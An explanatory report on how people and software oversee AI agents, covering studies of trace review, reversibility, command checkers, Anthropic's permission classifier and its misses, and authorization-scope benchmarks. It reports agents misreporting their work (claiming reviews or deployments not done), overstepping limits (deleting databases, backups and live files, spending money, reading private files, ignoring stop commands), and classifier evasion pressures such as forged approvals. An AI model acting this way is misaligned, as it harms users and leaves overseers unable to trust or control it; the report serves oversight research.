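*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 participants. The participants all worked for a large technology company and already knew about agents, so most users would probably find checking harder. The agent, Microsoft's Magentic-UI, operates a web browser. Its trace lists every action, with summaries in between and screenshots alongside.

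In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, these were the results:

| Task | Attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant in the basket | 1 of 9 |
| Save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website to a file | 5 of 10 |
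| Work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium | 10 of 12 |

In the one pizza order that went wrong, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log recorded three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the basket in the browser contained only two.

The other errors were harder to spot. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent did not scroll down to a section of examples, although the section's heading was visible. A screenshot can show what the agent saw, but not the recipes further down. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer, so the failures include some errors that people noticed but couldn't fix.

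### Three displays of a finished run

Participants had complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays for the second study:

- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions, in boxes joined by arrows.
- **Citation:** a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that open the relevant screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, for example that the family would bring no guests to a museum.

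Each participant judged three finished answers with each display, two of them wrong and one right. The full trace was always available.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

Each display came with different questions, so the flowchart's questions may have been harder. The researchers also prepared the displays by hand, and software might prepare them less well.

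People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that a summary of the process can hide a mistake in a single step, while a trace detailed enough to reveal the mistake overwhelms the reader. For example, "Search the site for tuna appetisers and save them" describes a complete search just as well as one that missed a section. A study by He and colleagues found a similar problem with plans, where people trusted flawed ones about as often as correct ones.

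Knowing the process can also help. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never read a review to see whether the reviewer had a child. Some people struggled with the specification because it was so detached from the process. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display.

### More confidence in wrong answers

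For the third study, the researchers combined the specification and the full trace in a new display. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the steps and screenshots behind it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They used the new display for four and the ordinary trace for the other four.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | g | 95% interval for g |
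|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results are spread. For the time taken to reject a wrong answer, the calculation is:

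g = J × (new average − old average) / s = 0.97 × (−41.2 / 61.7) ≈ −0.65

Here s is the standard deviation of the two sets of times combined, and J corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. By convention, an effect of 0.2 in either direction is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

With only 12 people, these estimates are very uncertain. The interval for time runs from a large saving to a slight slowdown, so the new display may not help people find errors faster. Over all eight answers, it saved an average of 12 seconds. The increase in confidence is also uncertain, since its interval only just excludes zero. A study this small can show how people go wrong, such as by believing a log without looking in the basket, but it cannot establish how often they do so.

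Participants made 37 correct judgments out of 48 with the new display and 35 with the ordinary trace. The published averages imply that the new display didn't help them catch more errors. They seem to have rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and the difference came from two right answers that they rejected when using the ordinary trace. They missed 11 wrong answers either way, but felt surer about those judgments with the new display.

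The researchers suspect the green ticks caused this, because the new display ticked a requirement even when the trace wrongly recorded it as met. Many participants also used the browser to redo the task themselves, which meant they gained little from the agent. The researchers note that this may have reduced the difference between the displays.

### Reports of work that agents had not done

The final message is much shorter than a trace, but it can be false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 agent reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agents had done. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

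Agents made many of these claims after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong branch and reported "Done". Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but it had relied on a check of the old version. A user who confirmed that the tests had passed or that the service was running would not have found either mistake.

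Yang and colleagues caution that 37% is not a rate for programming agents in general. The sessions came from developers who chose to publish them, and a long report counted even if only one minor claim in it was false.

Agents also claim to have read files they have not read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, by asking agents to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. It claimed a full review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%.

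Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed more, 77%, but their users knew to look again. The researchers used large collections with evidence spread across files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so it may be less common in short reviews.

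Rates like these depend heavily on which runs the researchers count. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing messages with the database in simulated customer service. Agents claimed success in 45% of the airline tasks they failed and 47% of the retail tasks they failed. But most runs succeeded, so false claims appeared in only 616 of 9,876 runs, or about 6%. In telecom support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, agents claimed success in only 3% of failures. This suggests independent checks can help, though Advani wants more settings of this kind before drawing a causal conclusion. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

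In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions recorded up to April 2026. Of the breakdowns that developers objected to, 22.6% involved a false report by the agent about its own work. That share grew over time, even though breakdowns as a whole became less frequent.

### A draft, an email and a backup

Checking afterwards is enough only if the user can easily inspect the result, someone notices any error in time, and the action can be undone.

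Undoing an action completely is a demanding standard. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three requirements: someone has saved the earlier state in full, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Three ordinary jobs compare as follows:

| | Easy to inspect? | Does the error appear in time? | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
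| Edited draft | Yes, by comparing versions | Usually, if the user checks before sharing it | Yes, if an earlier version exists |
| Sent email | Yes, in the sent folder | Only if the user looks before the recipient does | Not once the recipient has read it |
| Deleted backup | Often not, because everything else still works | Perhaps only when someone needs the backup | Only from another copy |

If an agent shortens a draft report and cuts an important paragraph, the user can compare the two versions and put the paragraph back. This is harder if a colleague has since added a section, because restoring the entire old file would erase the colleague's work. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with small test files. Merging the versions kept both people's work when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve changes that overlapped.

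A sent email can be as easy to read as a draft, but the user may have only seconds to undo it. Suppose the agent sends a confidential price list to the wrong client. The software can rewind the agent's conversation to before the email, but the client still has the prices. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's memory, which software can always roll back, from the agent's changes to the outside world, only some of which can be undone.

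The user can still send a correction, which engineers call a compensating action. According to *POLAR* (2026), agent designers have borrowed this idea from a 1987 database technique that responds to a failure by running such actions in reverse order. A refund may fully compensate for a mistaken payment, but a client who was sent a price by mistake will still know it after an apology. A mail program that holds each message for ten minutes before sending it would let the user check it as they would a draft, but this only helps if they look.

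A deleted backup can fail all three conditions. If an agent deletes only the backup, the website keeps running and customers notice nothing. The user may not find out until the main database fails, when it is too late to restore the data.

In April 2026, the car-rental software company PocketOS lost its main database and recent backups when an agent deleted the storage volume that held both, Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The agent deleted the volume in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the founder, Jer Crane, complained that Railway had not asked for confirmation.

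When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test system and had not checked. Such an admission may help prevent another accident, but it does not restore the data. The company had a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Cases this serious seem to be rare in programming. Tang and colleagues found that 90.5% of the breakdowns only wasted developers' effort or reduced their trust, 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 0.07%, or 11 of 16,118, caused damage that was hard to reverse. Five of those 11 affected something outside the project. These figures don't include errors that nobody noticed, and a language model graded the severity, matching human experts' grades only 64% of the time.

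Programmers also have unusually good ways to undo mistakes, because Git keeps earlier versions of their work. Agents that handle payments or other people's records seldom have an equivalent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined, and rarer still for completed payments and deletions. An undo button also helps little if the agent doesn't tell the user when it is uncertain, as the earlier agents often failed to do in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

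## Can a program or a second model do the checking?

Since people overlook many dangerous commands, software could check them instead. A checker can ask whether an action is well formed, whether it is harmful, and whether it is what the user wanted. Each question requires different knowledge, as the command `git push origin --delete retry-handling payment-form` shows:

| Question | What the checker has to know | Answer for this command |
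|---|---|---|
| Is it well formed? | The rules of Git and the shell | Yes |
| Is it harmful? | What the branches contain, who uses them, and whether copies exist | It depends on the project |
| Is it what the user wanted? | What the user meant by "old branches" | Only the user knows for certain |

### Catching invalid commands

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests a program that inspects shell commands before they run. The program checks whether a command follows the shell's grammar, whether the tool it calls is installed, and whether that tool accepts the options given, such as `--delete`. It looks up the options in lists extracted from help pages.

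The test set contained 9,930 commands for 482 programs. A fifth were valid examples from a collection that people maintain, and Althoubi made the rest by altering valid commands, for instance by adding an option that doesn't exist. The checker flagged 95.8% of the invalid commands and 10.0% of the valid ones. All the false alarms involved real options that were missing from the checker's lists. The grammar and installation checks alone flagged half of the invalid commands and none of the valid ones.

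Invalid commands are probably much rarer in an agent's normal work than in this test. If one command in 100 were invalid, then out of every 10,000 commands the checker would flag about 96 of the 100 invalid ones, but also 990 valid ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only if it fails the grammar or installation check, and only showing a warning if an option looks doubtful.

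The shell would reject many invalid commands anyway and return an error message the agent can read. Checks are more valuable when a mistake produces no error. For example, an agent may ask to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file after someone else has added a line near the top. In Althoubi's tests, edits addressed by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files after a shift of one line. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never changed the wrong text, as long as the software refused ambiguous matches.

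Althoubi acknowledges that this kind of checker doesn't test whether the intended change is correct. A command that deletes the wrong branches can pass all three checks.

### How Anthropic's classifier decides

Anthropic's classifier tries to answer the other two questions. In auto mode, reading and searching files needs no review, and neither do edits inside the project folder. Most other actions go to the classifier, which is itself a language model, and it handles them in two stages:

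1. A fast filter gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
2. If the filter flags the action, the model looks at the same material again, this time reasoning about it before it decides.

If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way.

Both stages read the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or its tool results. Anthropic leaves out the explanations because an agent might argue, for example, that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. When Anthropic included both explanations and results in a test, the classifier became worse at catching overreach. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but also blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

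Leaving out tool results also has a drawback. If an agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a search or made it up.

Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real actions | Overreach missed, in 52 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

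The slower review cleared most of the false alarms but also let through some actions that the filter had correctly flagged. The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 cases. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

The true rate could also be higher for reasons the interval doesn't cover. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast filter, so it may do worse on new ones. In August, the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the company's experiment with testers, but those commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous.

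In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as consent to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

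The difficulty isn't surprising, because the classifier, like the agent, has only the user's few words to go on. It can avoid guessing by blocking whatever the words don't clearly cover, but then a user who did want the old branches deleted from the server has to say so again. The classifier also isn't meant to catch unwanted actions that do little harm. If an agent rewrites the wrong paragraph of a file in the project, the edit goes ahead without review.

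### The loss of 48,000 files

A checker that correctly understands the request can still misjudge an action if the action's effect depends on something outside the command. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer reported on Reddit in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. The details come only from the developer's post, which has since been deleted.

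The developer had asked for 11 repairs to software that analyses stock-options data. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* explains that the agent was supposed to work on copies and leave the original files alone. For the last repair, it had to replace an old test copy with a new one, so it wrote a script to delete the old copy.

According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech news report, the old copy contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. In Windows, a junction looks like a folder but points to another folder. The script was written to avoid following symbolic links, which are similar pointers, but it still followed the junctions into the live project. It deleted 55,550 files in all, including the stored history that Git would have needed to restore the project.

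"Delete the old test copy" was a reasonable step, and the same script would have been harmless in a folder without junctions. To catch the error, a checker would have had to inspect the folder, work out where each file really was, and stop if any was outside the test copy. A classifier that doesn't read tool results would miss the danger even if an earlier listing had shown the junctions.

Other accidents are visible in the code. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an agent that was testing a check against dangerous deletions. The check correctly flagged the developer's home directory as dangerous to delete, but the test's cleanup step then deleted that directory because it reused the same variable name. The check didn't cover the cleanup step, though a careful reviewer could have found the mistake from the code alone.

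### Looking for evidence against an action

An agent can also examine the files, messages or accounts involved before it changes anything. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agent should look for evidence that the action is wrong. Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent finds the bill and the guest list, and both seem to support requesting money from everyone on the list. If it also looked for evidence against doing so, it could find a message from one guest cancelling.

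Their method, called BlackSwan, has three steps before any action that would change something:

1. The agent states the effect it expects, for example that everyone who ate will receive a request for an equal share.
2. It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, such as a guest on the list not having come.
3. It tests each of these doubts with actions that only read information, such as searching the messages. If it confirms one, it withdraws the action and writes a new one.

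Oh and colleagues tested this in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. On its 417 harder tasks, an agent using BlackSwan succeeded 84.7% of the time, compared with 58.4% for the same agent without any checks and 69.8% for the best competing method, which looks for evidence that an action is justified.

The agent has to write down its doubts before it starts looking for answers. In a separate comparison, asking how an action could be wrong raised the success rate by 5.6 percentage points when the agent listed its doubts first, but by only 0.1 points when it formed them as it went along. Oh and colleagues suggest that an agent that raises doubts while trying to resolve them tends to raise only those it expects to resolve easily.

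With three of the four models tested, the method used between 1.5 and 9.4 times as much computation as running without checks. The fourth model, which performed best without checks, improved less, from 77.5% to 83.5%. All the tests took place in simulations, where each task had a known correct outcome.

BlackSwan might have saved the 48,000 files if the agent had checked whether any folder in the test copy pointed somewhere else. But the agent would have had to consider junctions, and the script suggests it considered only symbolic links. BlackSwan is also less suited to finding changes the agent failed to make, because it examines only the actions the agent proposes. Such omissions remained the most common error, although BlackSwan left about a third fewer than the competing method.

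Looking for evidence also can't settle what an ambiguous request means, as Oh and colleagues concede. They suggest that an agent should ask the user when the same doubt keeps coming back. In the version they tested, the agent could still act when it couldn't confirm or rule out a doubt. Zhao and colleagues' stricter rule requires the agent to settle such a doubt or ask the user about it before acting. If a search doesn't show the second reservation for Sophia Silva, an agent using BlackSwan might suspect that it exists, find no way to check, and cancel the first one anyway.

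### From single actions to long tasks

Approving each action separately doesn't guarantee that the whole job is safe. For example, a deleted database can be restored while a backup exists, and deleting the backup does no immediate harm while the database exists. A checker that evaluates each deletion separately might allow both.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of ways to specify, verify and enforce what agents may do. It finds no system that gives a formal safety guarantee for an agent's whole task. The most mature approach is to monitor actions as the agent works, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

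Blocking bad steps also doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the job properly. In one study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions in simulated customer service. But in most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers stress that this result comes from a single study. They rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very low in certainty, so further research may produce quite different figures.

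### Turning a request into tests

A checker could judge the final result of a long task if it had a precise statement of what the user wanted. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) defines intent formalisation as translating an informal request into specifications that a computer can check. In Lahiri's example, a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user might want 1, 2, 3, 4 or might want both 2s removed, leaving 1, 3, 4.

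The user can settle this by confirming a test, such as "1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should give 1, 3, 4". A test covers only one input, but a specification can cover all of them by stating that the result should contain every number that occurs exactly once in the original list, and no others. Software can check the result against this rule each time the program runs, or sometimes prove that the program obeys it for every possible list.

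A system called TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, chooses which tests to show the user. It has a language model write several programs for the same request and looks for tests on which they disagree. The same idea works for "delete the old branches". Suppose the model writes four programs, which differ in how long a branch must have been idle and in whether they delete unmerged work:

| Example branch | 30 days, merged only | 30 days, any | 90 days, merged only | 90 days, any | Score |
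|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, idle for 60 days | Delete | Delete | Keep | Keep | 2/2 = 1 |
| Unmerged, idle for 120 days | Keep | Delete | Keep | Delete | 2/2 = 1 |
| Unmerged, idle for 60 days | Keep | Delete | Keep | Keep | 1/3 |
| Merged, idle for 120 days | Delete | Delete | Delete | Delete | 0/4 = 0 |

The score is the size of the smaller group of programs divided by the size of the larger one. A score of 1 means either answer removes half of the programs. If the user wants to keep the branches in the first two rows, only "90 days, merged only" remains. The user has chosen an exact rule by judging two examples, without reading any code.

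Telling apart all 24 readings of "clean up old branches" would sometimes take at least five yes-or-no answers, since four distinguish only 16 possibilities. The system also can't ask about a reading that none of its programs represents. If all four programs delete branches from the server, no test will reveal that the user meant the branches on the laptop.

### Fifteen programmers using TiCoder

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested TiCoder with 15 people who knew Python. In each of three tasks, participants had to find the one correct program among five that did nearly the same thing. Each person did one task without help, one in which they first judged two proposed tests as right or wrong, and one in which they first supplied the expected outputs themselves. TiCoder then removed the programs that contradicted their answers.

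On average, people chose correctly 40% of the time without help, 84% after judging tests and 64% after supplying outputs. Only the improvement from judging tests was statistically significant. GPT-3.5, which is now outdated, wrote the incorrect programs, but the finding about people may still hold. Lahiri later described the participants as professional developers, though the study lists nine of the 15 as academics. Nobody has shown that people who can't program would do as well.

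The participants' mistakes show where this method can fail. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the system had proposed it. A wrong answer removes every correct program, so the user can end up confirming a specification for the wrong result. The researchers therefore want users to be able to skip a test when they aren't sure.

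The researchers also simulated a user who always answers correctly. Within five questions, the share of tasks on which the system's top choice was correct rose by an average of about 46 percentage points. Real users would probably gain less.

### Does a specification only move the problem?

One objection to formal checking is that even if a computer can prove that a result meets its specification, someone still has to check that the specification states what the user wanted. Lahiri accepts that only the user can ultimately judge this.

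Translation errors support the objection. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language preserved the original meaning. People also miss errors in specifications. Lahiri describes a program meant to find the numbers two lists share. Expert reviewers rated its specification "strong", although it required only that the result contain no duplicates and that every number in it appear in both lists. An empty result always satisfies those conditions.

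Software can sometimes find such gaps by trying wrong results, as in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), an earlier paper by Lahiri. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3:

| Result tried | Original specification | With the added rule that every shared number must appear |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
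| 2, 5 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Empty | Accepts | Rejects |

The original specification rejects only one of the three wrong results, while the corrected one rejects all three. A rule that an agent may delete only merged branches has a similar gap, because an agent that deletes nothing also obeys it. This technique reduces the user's work but doesn't eliminate it, because the software first needs some correct examples.

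But the objection is too strong, because the remaining problem can be much smaller than the original one, as with the payroll firewall. TiCoder's participants were also better at judging examples than programs.

A specification can also be useful without stating everything the user wants. The developer who lost 48,000 files had told the agent to leave the originals alone. The rule "Change nothing outside the test copy" states that in one line. The computer could have enforced it, even if nobody knew about the junctions, by running the script under an account with no permission to change the live project.

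It is much harder to write a short rule that defines which branches are old or decides whether a rewritten report is better. Lahiri also notes that most research so far concerns small, self-contained functions, and researchers still have to work out how to specify programs with side effects. Sending an email, editing a shared document and buying a ticket are all side effects.

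## Do agents stay within what they were asked to do?

Specifications and checkers cover only part of what an agent does. For the rest, such as emailing a supplier or buying a ticket, the user relies on how the agent interprets the request. The actions that an instruction permits are its authorization scope, which is often much narrower than what the agent is able to do. For example, an agent asked to tidy branches on a laptop may hold a password that also lets it delete branches from the server, even if the user only wanted the laptop tidied.

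*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of promotions. Emily loses nothing important, so the agent would pass a safety test that looks for damage, even though she had asked only for suggestions and meant to decide for herself.

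A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 and charged them to his card. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts this and 694 other published incidents by type of failure. In 261 of the 695, the system went beyond what the user understood they had asked for. The share was about 38% both when the user took part in each step and when the system led the work, but the failures took different forms. An image tool asked for a more professional portrait lightened a student's skin, while Operator spent money. The incidents come from public databases, which record cases that attract attention, so the counts don't show how often agents overstep.

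### The comparison with human agents

People have long delegated work to lawyers, brokers and estate agents, and the law has rules for this. Zhang and colleagues quote the American Law Institute's definition of agency, in which a principal and an agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent's most basic obligation is to act within the scope the principal has granted. An estate agent who was asked only to find buyers but signs a sale without permission has overstepped, even if the price is excellent. By the same reasoning, Emily can object even if she has lost nothing.

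The comparison is limited because the legal definition describes two people who both consent, and a program can't consent in that sense or be held responsible for its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues note that a professional may be held responsible for what their agent does. The program also has less precise limits than most software, because administrators usually define access with exact permissions, while an agent has to infer its limits from a sentence.

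### The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic set

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, ask clarifying questions as appropriate, and control side effects so that mistakes do less harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, adds that when an instruction leaves out details, an agent should fill them in itself while limiting its effects on the real world.

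OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and gives clearer guidance on authorization. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, compares the old and new texts. A model should now check with users when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection. It should also seek clarification as needed or offer safer alternatives.

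The rule about side effects has moved from the "root" level, which OpenAI reserves for itself, to the "user" level, where a user can explicitly override it. thezvi regrets the change but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference. The change fits the idea that users set the scope of a task, but a user who waives the rule may not know which side effects to expect.

Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith. Anthropic has published an edition dated January 2026, and the document was still on its website in November. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They think firm rules make most sense when errors are so serious that people must be able to predict and evaluate the behaviour, when a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. They also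 want Claude not to undermine legitimate human checks on it, such as an instruction to stop an action.

thezvi describes OpenAI's approach as a set of principles and rules, and Anthropic's as an emphasis on character. In practice the two overlap. Anthropic's rule for Claude Code's permission classifier, for example, is strict: whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By Askell and Carlsmith's criteria, there is a good case for an equally firm rule against deleting data that nobody can restore, because such errors are costly and a vague request leaves plenty of room for misjudgement.

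Neither company claims that its models always behave as described. OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI released another model of that generation, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

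### AuthorizationBench

Zhang and colleagues tested how well agents keep to their scope with AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks from October 2026. They started with 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and used language models to create variations, for instance by moving a case from office work to healthcare. Each task has a contract with three parts. For the branch request, it might look like this:

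- **Instruction:** "Clean up old branches."
- **Completion:** the old merged branches on the user's laptop are gone.
- **Out of scope:** deleting any branch from the server.

A run counts as complete if the agent meets at least one completion criterion, and as out of scope if the agent takes at least one of the listed actions, so a run can be both. The test environment makes out-of-scope actions possible, but the agent never needs them to complete the task.

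Each task also puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. The researchers identified 14 kinds, including these six:

| Pressure | How it might arise with "clean up old branches" |
|---|---|
| Vague scope | The request does not say where to stop |
| Outdated instruction | Last month the user said to delete everything from a cancelled project, which has since restarted |
| Tempting neighbour | An unused database appears next to the branches |
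| Inconvenient proper route | Each deletion needs a form, but another command skips it |
| Persuasion | A colleague with no authority over the task comments that the payment branch can obviously go |
| Forged approval | An attacker has planted a file stating that the user approved all deletions |

The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 at low and high reasoning effort, in three versions of the software that connects a model to its tools. Across the 24 combinations and 6,864 runs, agents went beyond what they were asked to do 19.2% of the time, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination. The software also affected the rate, which for GPT-5.6 Sol was 13.5% with OpenAI's software and 18.9% with Anthropic's.

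Agents went beyond what they were asked to do about as often when they finished the job as when they didn't. They overstepped in 1,209 of the 6,327 completed runs, or 19.1%, and the published percentages imply a rate of about 20% for the rest. In one unfinished run, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash for this quarter's target figure, which was in the agent's workspace. The agent listed the computer's running programs, searched folders outside the workspace and read a private finance file before it ran out of steps.

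More reasoning did not help overall. The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, and none of the 12 comparisons for individual models and software was statistically significant after correction. But in one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, more reasoning made an agent far more likely to look up the second reservation. Reasoning may help more when the missing fact is in a record the agent can open than when it depends on what the user would have wanted.

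In 87 pairs of tasks, agents went beyond what they were asked to do more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than when a third party had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). In 91 other pairs, the rate was 17.9% when overstepping caused direct harm and 20.8% when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained agents to avoid harmful outcomes more than to respect the limits of a request.

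Agents probably overstep less often in everyday use than the 19.2% measured in this test, because Zhang and colleagues built every task around a known kind of overreach that many everyday jobs would not prompt. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one therefore holds only for tasks like theirs. However, the test could also miss some oversteps, because it counts only the actions listed in each contract. Runs were limited to 35 turns and about five minutes, so the results may not apply to jobs that last for hours.

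Even a careful judge can find it hard to tell whether an agent did more than it was asked to do. A language model graded the runs and agreed with a human reviewer on 97 of 100. In one disagreement, a user had asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. The AI agent also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human reviewer considered these additions out of scope, while the language model classified them as useful context.

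### When agents asked the user

Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others. Adjusted for the model, software, reasoning effort and subject area, the odds of overstepping were 40% lower in runs where the agent consulted the user (odds ratio 0.60, 95% interval 0.48 to 0.75).

Asking the user may not have caused all of this difference, because the agents chose when to ask and the adjustment did not account for the kind of pressure in each task. An agent might ask about a vague request but not about a forged approval, which appears to settle the matter. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user most, in 45.6% of runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped least, in about 15.4%. Researchers could measure the effect of asking by running the same tasks with and without a way to reach the user.

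The simulated user was also unusually helpful. It was another language model that had the contract's list of out-of-scope actions and instructions to refuse them. A real user may be asleep, may not understand the question, or may approve something harmful out of habit. Zhang and colleagues want studies with real people before anyone treats the lower rate as a benefit of asking the user.

Even if asking the user accounted for the entire 7.6-percentage-point difference, an agent would have to ask in about 13 runs to prevent one overstep (1 ÷ 0.076). In everyday work, where agents have fewer opportunities to overstep, it would probably have to ask in more.

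### The inbox and PocketOS deletions

In February 2026, a user asked an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for personal agents, to go through her Gmail inbox and wait for her approval before acting. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. It continued despite repeated stop commands, according to Wang and colleagues' summary.

According to the user, the software apparently dropped her instruction to wait when it summarised the earlier part of a long conversation. If so, the instruction was missing from the text the model used to choose its next actions, and the model did not consider and reject it. Repeating the instruction with every step would have made this loss less likely. A stop command typed into a chat works only if the software delivers it and the model obeys it, whereas closing the program depends on neither.

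In April, an agent deleted PocketOS's database and backups, and this did not depend on a forgotten instruction. The agent had enough access to delete them, but that did not give it permission. To stay within its scope, it would have had to find out what the storage volume contained, or ask, before deleting it. Wang and colleagues list what appears to be the same case among failures that left people no real chance to intervene.

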